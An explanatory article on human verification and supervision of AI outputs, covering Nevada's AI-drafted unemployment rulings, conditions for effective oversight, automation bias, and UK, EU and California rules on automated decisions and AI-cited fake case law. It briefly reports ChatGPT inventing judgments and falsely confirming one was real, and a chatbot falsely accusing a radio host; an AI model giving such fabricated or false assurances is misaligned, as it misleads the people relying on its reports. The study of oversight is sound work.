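# Human Verification and Supervision of AI Outputs

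## What human review of AI output is for

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has produced, before or after it takes effect, and can accept, change or reject it. Hospitals, employers and public agencies rely on it where a wrong output could deprive someone of a treatment, a job or an income. Human review is easy to announce but much harder to make effective, mostly because of the reviewer's situation rather than their diligence.

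When someone in Nevada contests a decision on unemployment benefits, an official called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. In March 2026 the state's employment agency was about to hand the drafting to a tool run by Google, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, also carried by AP (2026). The tool reads the material from the hearing, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling in about five minutes. The referee must sign each ruling before it goes out. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, written shortly after the state approved the contract in 2024, reports that a referee who disagrees with the draft revises it, and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

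Suppose the draft refuses benefits to a claimant. Google is the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The agency is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work. The referee is the user, because she relies on the draft to do her job, and also the reviewer, the person the agency assigned to check it. One person is often both user and reviewer, like the radiologist in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) who uses a diagnostic tool and also overrides its mistakes. The claimant has none of these roles, and Nevada does not require her consent before the tool handles her appeal.

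### Checking an output and watching a system

The referee is doing verification when she opens the Nevada statutes to see whether the cited section says what the draft claims. Verification means checking an output against evidence that does not come from the system that produced it, so rereading the tool's own summary does not count, however carefully she does it. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes her task as verifying the software's findings and the relevant sections of law. Because she held the hearing, she can also compare the draft with what the witnesses told her, an advantage many reviewers lack.

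Supervision, or oversight, means watching how a system behaves over many outputs and intervening when needed. In Nevada, a governance committee was to meet weekly while engineers tuned the model and quarterly after launch, to look for bias and hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact). Supervision can't replace checking individual outputs, or the reverse. A referee may catch a wrong citation in one draft but be unable to notice that the tool refuses one group of claimants too often, because that pattern shows only across hundreds of cases. A committee that reviews quarterly figures will be too late to help a claimant whose draft cited the wrong law.

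The timing of a check limits what it can achieve. Review before the decision can stop an error from reaching anyone. For that reason, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind. Monitoring during operation uses logs, error counts or alerts so that someone can correct or halt a running system. An audit afterwards examines decisions already in force. It may expose a pattern and lead to a repair, but by then a claimant may have gone months without income. In Nevada, there is also a legal reason to catch errors early. Elizabeth Carmona, an attorney with Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. A fact that the tool invented and the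 referee signed might therefore survive in court.

datacraft's *Human oversight*, a guidance page that adapts EU wording, defines two common terms for the person's role. "Human in the loop" means human intervention in every decision of the system. "Human on the loop" means human intervention during design and, while the system runs, through means such as monitoring. By these definitions, the referee is in the loop and the governance committee is on the loop. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) accepts both arrangements but says that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs.

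Neither phrase reveals much about quality. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that "in the loop" covers trivial monitoring, a single action at the end of the process, and involved interaction between person and machine, and that these can lead to very different outcomes. A referee who only signs performs a single action at the end. One who reopens the file and tests the draft's reasoning comes closer to involved interaction, but both would look the same on an organisation chart. *Humans in the Loop* (2023) urges policymakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine rather than carelessly place a person inside it.

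### Taking over, catching errors, doing better together

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe. They name three ways to do this, from easiest to hardest: handover, error detection and synergy.

In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the hearing transcript is garbled and the tool stops with an error message, the referee writes the ruling herself. She has to know the case and have kept up the skill, but she does not have to discover the failure. This works only if the system signals the problem, and the EDPS warns against assuming that it will. Many automated systems cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities, and some have no mechanism for passing a case to a person. A benefits system ought to alert an official when income records conflict with the income someone declared,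 but it will do so only if its designers built that in.

In error detection, nothing signals to the reviewer which drafts are wrong. A draft based on the wrong law has the same layout and assured tone as one based on the right law. Nevada's contract required a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers would judge nine in ten decisions correct. At that rate, a referee reviewing a hundred drafts can expect about ten bad ones. She needs all the skill that a handover requires, and she must also identify the bad drafts.

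Synergy means that person and machine together outperform either one alone, and this requires the reviewer to leave good outputs as they are. To see how hard this is, suppose that ninety of the hundred drafts are right and ten are wrong. The referee corrects six of the wrong ones but, out of misplaced doubt, spoils eight of the right ones. Her catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that she detects, is 60%. Her false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that she wrongly rejects, is about 9%. The agency ends up with 88 correct decisions, two fewer than if nobody had reviewed the drafts. Because correct drafts outnumber wrong ones nine to one, her review improves the total only if her catch rate is more than nine times her false alarm rate (assuming that she repairs every error she catches and that every false alarm ends in a wrong ruling). Even then, the pair achieves synergy only if the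 total also beats what she would have managed without the tool.

Nevada's officials promise that human review will catch errors, but their timetable may not allow for it. The tool drafts a ruling in five minutes and the agency expects review to take another 10 to 30, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes. Without the tool, a ruling takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool therefore saves no time on the simplest appeals, and the savings must come from the complex ones, where half an hour of checking replaces hours of work. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the tool saves time only if the review is "very cursory". That is probably too strong for citations, since looking one up takes less time than finding the right law from scratch, but it is much closer to the truth for omissions. During testing, the tool sometimes failed to gather information from all the appeal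 documents, and a referee can notice a missing document only if she knows the whole file.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The referee needs all four for her review to reduce the risk to the claimant. She might, for example, receive a draft that refuses benefits because of a Nevada law that doesn't apply. The tool sometimes referred to an incorrect law in tests, though the agency's director says his staff have since fixed this.

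Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. The referee can rewrite the ruling, so she formally has causal power. But Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Poland's public employment service came close to this between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so an adviser could see that a classification was wrong and still be unable to change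 it.

Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. The referee has it if she can consult the statute and the full record and knows that the tool has confused laws before. If she has only the draft and a few minutes, she can correct the ruling but has no reason to think it needs correcting. It also matters when she sees the draft, because a person who sees the machine's conclusion first tends to notice the facts that agree with it.

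Self-control means that an overseer can decide on any course open to her and follow through. Illness, severe lack of sleep, or monotonous work can take it away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. Similarly, a referee who has spent the day reading near-identical drafts may look at a wrong citation, with the statute open beside her, and not notice the error.

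Reviewers have fitting intentions when they want to do the job properly, which here means protecting claimants from wrong decisions while giving due weight to other interests. When reviewers lack these intentions, the cause is commonly pressure from their employer and rarely ill will. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an almost isolated case of such pressure. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and, according to the EDPS, had the theoretical power and understanding to override them. But performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review, which led to widespread injustice.

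The Nevada referee works under some of the same pressure. The agency once had a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals, though it had cut this to under 5,000 by 2024. She is responsible both for getting decisions out and for finding fault with them, a role conflict of the kind Sterz and colleagues list among the threats to fitting intentions. They also suspect that people will let an output stand if overriding it means filing a report. Nevada's plan to investigate every discrepancy is a sensible way to improve the tool, but it means that disagreeing with a draft starts an investigation, while agreeing takes only a signature. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency's entry for a technology award, reports a cut of up to 75% in turnaround time but no figure for wrong drafts that referees caught, which gives some idea of what the agency measures. The reported time saving is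 also hard to reconcile with the news, months later, that the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals.

The definition requires all four conditions, so strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. Each condition comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues call an overseer effective when she is effective enough for the context. They add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so a referee who lacks one of them is a poor safeguard and is hard to blame fairly. The conditions may also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study in which people oversaw a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are reports of how people felt, and they do not show that those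 participants oversaw the drone less well.

### Automation bias and Bainbridge's irony

A referee who meets all four conditions in her first week with the tool may no longer meet them after a year of good drafts. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, say it can persist in the face of contradictory information, as when a referee sees that the statute contradicts the draft and signs anyway. Sterz and colleagues use an older definition from psychology, in which the automated result serves "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That describes a referee who never opens the statute. Warning a referee about bias will not help if she never received the documents, because what she lacks is information.

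The bias gets stronger when the machine performs well. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational for people to pay attention to other things, and if nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit that psychologists call learned carelessness. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator who opposes relying on the tool, told The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

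Supervising a reliable machine erodes an operator's skill as well as their attention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at operators in industrial plants and on flight decks and found that automation could worsen the problems it was meant to remove. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, take her term "irony" to mean a solution that increases a problem. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skill fades without use, and so does the ability to recall how the process behaves, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, and by then they have had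 hardly any practice.

Bainbridge argues that people are also poor at monitoring. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the decision, a human has no clear basis for judging the computer's answer, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

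Not all of this applies to office work. A benefits referee does not have to react within seconds, and she has a document to examine rather than a dial to watch. Nevada also bought the tool to get decisions sooner, not because referees judged badly. She can do her task if she gets the time, but the added checking may hurt her performance. In one 1980 study that Bainbridge cites, computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

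Bainbridge's concern about the loss of skill applies to AI review with little change. She worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Nevada's present referees learned to decide appeals by deciding them, but their successors may learn from the tool, which Nevada DETR recommends as an "invaluable onboarding and reference tool for staff". A referee who has learned the law from the tool's drafts will be badly placed to notice when a draft gets the law wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them.

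## Finding out when the law requires a human reviewer

An organisation's legal duty to have a human reviewer depends on whether its system makes a decision about a person, whether the decision affects that person significantly, whether it is made without real human influence, and which jurisdiction's law applies. It helps to take these questions in order, because most data protection rules on automated decisions don't apply once an answer is "no".

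Suppose a warehouse uses software to score each employee's productivity and recommend dismissing anyone whose score stays low for a month. One employee was off work for two weeks with a back injury. The software counted those weeks as zero output and has now recommended that her manager dismiss her.

### A decision with a significant effect

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), works through these questions with examples in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The guidance is also of some use outside the UK, because UK law comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and keeps its wording on significant effects.

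The ICO uses "decision" to mean a conclusion, reached after some analysis, that may influence what others do or engage a person's rights. If a shop accepts only certain payment cards, the shop has made that decision and its card terminal only applies the rule. A lettings platform makes a decision about a person when it weighs their rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour and then refuses them a lease. The warehouse software resembles the lettings platform because it evaluated the employee, even if a manager chose the cut-off score.

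A decision is significant if it has a legal effect, such as granting or refusing a benefit, a visa or a licence, or if it changes someone's circumstances, opportunities or choices to a similar degree. Unemployment appeals like those in Nevada would qualify under both tests, since the claimant has a legal entitlement at stake and may need the money for rent. Dismissing an employee clearly qualifies too, but a streaming service's film recommendations usually do not.

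Many decisions fall in between, and the same decision can affect one person greatly and another hardly at all. The ICO gives the example of an automated fraud check that freezes a bank account, which can affect other parts of the customer's life. It also warns that a decision with little impact on most people may be significant for children. The ICO's view is that an organisation should apply the legal safeguards to everyone if it cannot confidently tell who will be significantly affected.

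### A person with real influence

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which rewrote the UK rules, treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's draft lists what a person must do for their involvement to count as meaningful. They should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and consider the data and factors behind the decision.

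The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. If a manager examines one dismissal in twenty, the other nineteen have had no human involvement. Sampling can help measure how well review works, but it does not change the legal status of the cases outside the sample. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. The people who designed the system do not count as reviewers, because they finished their work before any case came up, and neither does a clerk who only enters the data. The ICO also expects the organisation to record how the human took part.

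In one of its examples, a bank's software sets customers' credit limits in real time, and a human looks at a case only if the customer complains. That decision is solely automated, even if the complaints team is good. In another, a factory worker's pay for each shift depends on an algorithm's prediction of his productivity. Nobody reviews the figure, so this decision is also solely automated.

The ICO is more lenient about an employer whose clocking-in system flags a worker for repeated lateness. A human resources manager looks at the data and decides to issue a warning, and the ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. The example would be more helpful if it described how the manager reviewed the data. If the clock was wrong, a manager who read only its data could not notice the error.

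Under the Act, anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as performance at work. The ICO explains that profiling is often so complex that a reviewer struggles to explain or challenge the result. A manager can check a count of late arrivals against a timesheet, but a productivity score that combines a dozen measurements is much harder to check. The warehouse would need to show that she understood it.

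Organisations often get this question wrong. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, and Keystone Law (2026) quotes the ICO's main finding that many of those who automate hiring are probably making solely automated decisions. Keystone Law infers that employers do not realise this. Thirty conversations cannot establish how common the mistake is nationally, but the ICO's draft impact assessment also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

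### European Union: the GDPR now, the AI Act from December 2027

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

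Human review therefore has two roles in the law. It determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is also one of the things an organisation may owe to the people affected. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI and Shoosmiths for London's public sector, makes this observation about the UK article derived from Article 22. The warehouse could stay outside Article 22 by putting a competent manager in charge of dismissals. Or, if it can find an exception, it could let the software decide and provide a human to anyone who asks. It would have trouble finding an exception, because a manager can decide a dismissal perfectly well, which makes automation hardly necessary for the contract, and few employees are free to refuse consent to their employer.

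The GDPR does not define how much human involvement is enough. EDPS guidance, which does not bind private employers, describes meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves decisions, rather than a formality. This test is in one respect harder to meet than the ICO's, because it depends on whether decisions improve as well as on what the reviewer was able and authorised to do.

The EU AI Act's main duties on human oversight, by contrast, depend on the system's purpose, so they apply even if a person makes every final decision. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, law enforcement, migration, the courts and access to essential services. One example is software that scores employees and recommends dismissals.

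Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable her to remain aware of automation bias, but she may be aware of the bias and still fail to resist it, and a provider might try to meet this duty with a paragraph in the manual. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, is more hopeful about Article 14 because it addresses what oversight consists of, rather than only whether a human is present.

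Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

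Article 26 requires the deployer, here the warehouse, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A junior clerk who cannot refuse a recommendation would not qualify. The article sets no minimum time per case and does not mention targets that reward speed, but an employer that gives its reviewer one minute per dismissal will find it hard to argue that it supported her.

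None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days before that the EU postponed them by publishing Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The EU delayed the duties mainly because technical standards were late and guidance was missing. Until the duties start, an employee in the EU who wants a human to consider her dismissal has to rely on the GDPR and ordinary employment law.

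The AI Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty that has applied to all AI systems since February 2025. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of it, and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. FPF calls the change slight, and for most office staff it may be. A deployer should still train its reviewers, because Article 26 will separately require training for anyone who oversees a high-risk system.

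### United Kingdom: safeguards in place of a prohibition

Section 80 of the 2025 Act replaced the UK's own copy of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, with effect from 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO as describing this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions" to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

Article 22A defines solely automated decisions and significant decisions. Under Article 22C, an organisation may let a system take significant decisions alone if it tells people about those decisions and enables them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In most cases, then, UK law requires a human reviewer to be available after the decision but not before it.

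Article 22B restores the earlier requirement for a human reviewer in some cases. A system may not take a decision that draws on especially sensitive data, such as information about health, without human involvement, with two exceptions. One is when the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision. The other is when a contract or the law makes the decision necessary or permissible and there is also a substantial public interest in using the data. An organisation whose legal ground for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a list of purposes approved in advance, must involve a human meaningfully in every significant decision, without exception.

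Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that a certain type of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out a practice that has become an empty formality, but could also declare that a quick approval is enough.

The Act has separate rules for public security. For the police, a decision counts as significant only if it has adverse effects. A force can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The intelligence services have a much looser test, under which a decision counts as automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An official who has an override button but never uses it would satisfy that test, but would fail the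 one for employers.

The ICO's criteria could still change. The ICO consulted on the draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and it was still a draft in June. The ICO plans to withdraw its previous guidance when the new version is final, so anyone designing a review process should check which version is current. The Act is in force regardless, and a court could read "meaningful" more strictly or more loosely than the ICO does.

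Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks the law is too weak. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it describes the legal landscape as "patchy and confused" and reports hearing of systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes the committee's conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee thinks a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach her own objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

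The committee's requirement of independence goes beyond what the ICO asks for. A manager who reads the recommendation first and then looks through the file for confirmation could meet each of the ICO's criteria and still fall short of the committee's standard. The committee also wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) lists further proposals, including prior approval for high-risk systems and a duty to disclose the use of AI in decisions with significant effects. These remain proposals, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's two-month deadline to respond passed with no commitments.

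### California: "solely" and "primarily"

California's SB 947, which its supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, covers far fewer decisions but gives the reviewer a more specific task. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. A year before signing it, the governor vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, which Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) identifies as its forerunner. The California Senate's press release *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) describes SB 947 as the first such law in the United States.

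The law requires human review for discipline and dismissal, but not for hiring, pay or promotion. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Such systems include any software that uses statistics or machine learning to issue a score or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement, if it materially affects people. This covers the warehouse's software, but not a spam filter, a calculator or an ordinary database.

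An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If she cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The ICO's criteria require that a reviewer be able to change a decision, but they do not specify what must happen when she finds the evidence inadequate.

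The enacted text has a weakness, however, because it also lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the data "collected or used to produce" the output. In the warehouse, that data shows two weeks in which the employee handled no goods. A manager who compares the score with the data will find that they agree, because the arithmetic is correct and the mistake is treating sick leave as idleness. She would discover the mistake at once from the personnel file, which the law allows but does not require her to consult.

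Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One version, described in the California Legislature's *SB 947*, required an employer to order an independent investigation even if it used a system only "to assist" in a dismissal. By June 2026, the bill required the investigation only if the employer relied primarily on the system, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's analysis, *SB 947* (2026). The final text dropped the words "independent investigation" and added the option of using the system's own data.

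The marked-up summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show other late cuts. Lawmakers replaced "worker", which had included independent contractors, with "employee", and removed most references to "deactivation", the usual word for shutting a gig worker out of an app. They also removed a worker's right to sue the employer directly. Public prosecutors and the state's Labor Commissioner can now enforce the law, but the Commissioner is no longer required to act. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is minor for a large employer unless there are hundreds of violations or a court adds the further remedies that the law allows.

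Unions and businesses disagreed over whether California needed the law. The bill's author cited a California software developer whose employer's system dismissed him because of a data error. The system locked him out of the building and his computer without any human involvement, and he went three weeks without pay before the company corrected the mistake. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies replied that the bill was not tailored to such cases and would expose even the smallest employers to costly litigation. The first objection had some force against the early drafts, which covered any assistance from software. It is weaker against the enacted law, which bans employers from relying "solely" on a system, as the developer's employer did.

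To prepare, employers first need to know which tools they use. CDF Labor Law (2026) advises them to list every one that scores, ranks, flags, schedules or evaluates workers, including those they license from vendors.

### The warehouse dismissal under each law

The result for the injured employee depends on where she works and on what her manager does with the recommendation.

| What happens | EU (GDPR) | UK | California, from July 2027 |
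|---|---|---|---|
| The software dismisses her on its own | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Lawful with safeguards, but restricted if it uses health data | Unlawful |
| Her manager signs without opening the file | Probably the same as above | The same as above, on the ICO's draft criteria | Unlawful, because nobody corroborated the score |
| Her manager investigates and decides for her own reasons | Outside Article 22 | Outside Articles 22A to 22D | Lawful, perhaps with no duty to notify her |

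In the EU, the AI Act will apply to all three situations from December 2027. The provider will have to build software that the manager can understand and overrule, and the warehouse will have to choose a manager with the competence and authority to do both. Neither duty entitles the employee to a new decision, so she will still have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if she wants a human to reconsider her case.

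Under the UK rule on health data, the warehouse can hardly ever let software dismiss anyone alone if it reads sick notes to excuse absences, because it is then using health data. Software that ignores the reasons for an absence and simply records no output, as here, may avoid that restriction even though it treats the worker less fairly. Data protection law could then allow the software to dismiss her, and she would have to ask for a human review afterwards. The manager who takes up her request could find the mistake in the leave records within a minute.

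In California she has the best chance of a proper check before she loses her job, provided her manager opens the personnel file. She would also receive a written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated its output. The notice must name someone she can contact. She can also request a description of her own data, which might be how she learns about the two weeks of zeros.

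### Whether a token signature is enough

Critics of such laws argue that they encourage token reviews. In the EU and the UK, a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions and the rights they confer, so an employer has a reason to hire someone to sign and call the signature a review. Crick cites Ben Green's 2022 study of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what many of these policies require, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems.

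The ICO's draft partly answers the objection, because a signature alone satisfies few of its criteria. If the manager did not look at the relevant factors or does not understand the score, the dismissal remains solely automated and the warehouse must still give the employee all the safeguards. Reviewing a sample of decisions or appointing a manager to hear complaints does not remove that obligation. The requirement to keep a record gives the regulator something to examine, but a ticked box on a form would also count as a record. The draft criteria do not mention time spent per case or the number of recommendations refused, which would be better evidence.

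It is harder to see how the employee would find out. Her right to information under Article 22C exists only if the decision was solely automated, and the employer is the first to judge whether it was. A warehouse operator that sincerely believes its manager's signature counts as human review will not tell her about the software, and she may have no reason to complain. The Joint Committee's proposed duty to disclose the use of AI would help, since it would not depend on the employer's opinion of its own review.

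SB 947 has the same gap, because an employer that thinks it relied on the system a good deal, but not "primarily", need not send the notice. The law does not define "primarily", but it does put the burden of proof on the employer. Once the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it complied with the rules on corroboration and notice. The first would be hard to prove if a manager had approved two hundred recommendations in an afternoon. This burden of proof is probably the most useful of the provisions against token review, but it works only once someone has brought a case.

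British public bodies face another test, which applies however automated the decision was. In a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester, the House of Lords asked whether a minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Judges have applied this duty of inquiry to public decisions ever since. If a council officer dismissed an employee or refused a benefit because of a score, without finding out what the score measured, a claimant could argue that the officer had not made reasonable inquiries, even though a human made the decision. However, courts give public bodies considerable freedom to decide how much inquiry is enough, and the duty does not bind a private warehouse.

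## Settling who answers for an AI output

When a warehouse wrongly dismisses someone because of a software score, the vendor can cite a contract that required the warehouse to check the results. The warehouse can say that its manager signed off on the dismissal, and the manager can say that she trusted the software her employer gave her. The duty to check usually falls on the user, because providers assign it to users by contract and professions such as law hold their members responsible for whatever they sign. When the output harms a customer or client, however, the deployer is often held legally responsible rather than the individual user.

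### What the providers' terms require

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) govern individual use of ChatGPT outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Under these terms, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" for their use case before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate, and they accept that they use it at their "sole risk". OpenAI excludes liability for indirect losses such as lost profits. It limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service over the previous twelve months, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240.

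Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy", because detail and specificity can make an output seem accurate. Users are also responsible for every action Claude takes on their behalf. Anthropic caps its liability at the greater of $100 and six months' payments, so a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $120. Individual users must also cover Anthropic's costs if their breach of the terms leads to a claim against the company, whereas OpenAI requires this only of businesses.

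In its consumer terms for Copilot, Microsoft (2025) describes the product as "for entertainment purposes only" and makes users "solely responsible" for actions they ask it to take. The entertainment description is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's (2026) note on Copilot for individuals, which presents it as a tool for drafting documents, analysing files and sending email. According to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*, the company has confirmed that the wording needs an update. Google's help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* advises people not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice, and to "double-check its responses" because Gemini may be wrong about people.

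The duty stays with the customer even on a paid business account. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating their accuracy. The consumer terms also forbid some uses, however careful the user is. For example, a manager may not use ChatGPT's output about an employee to make an employment decision. If she pastes his record into her personal account and dismisses him based on the answer, she breaches the contract even if the answer was right.

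A contract binds only the people who accept it, but a warning may weaken the legal claim of someone who never saw it. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the answer falsely said that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings to the journalist, which Walters had never seen, meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the text as fact.

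A warning worked well in that case because the journalist could look up the lawsuit and soon found that the accusation was false. But a general warning is a weak aid to checking. Microsoft reminds Copilot's users on screen that it can make mistakes, but the same reminder appears with right and wrong answers, so users can't use it to decide which answer to check.

### Lawyers who sign for invented cases

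Lawyers owe duties to courts and clients whatever their software contract says. *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, made this widely known in June 2023. One of the passenger's lawyers had researched the claim with ChatGPT, which invented several judgments. He asked ChatGPT whether one was real instead of verifying them, and the reply was yes. A colleague then signed the brief without reading the cases.

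Judge P. Kevin Castel in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). One of the lawyers shared the penalty although he had never used ChatGPT for the case. Under US federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry.

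The High Court of England and Wales took the same position in *Ayinde* in June 2025, which covered two cases. In the first, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a homeless man seeking housing from a London council. In the second, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, the client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor, who should have reviewed it, had filed it unchecked. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist.

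The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before relying on it, whether they did the research themselves or received it from someone else. It compared this with the existing duty to check a trainee's work or the results of an internet search. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation. It also expected the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, since written guidance had not been enough.

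In 2026, a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. A lawyer can therefore use AI without opening a chatbot, and a policy that covers only approved AI tools would not cover that use.

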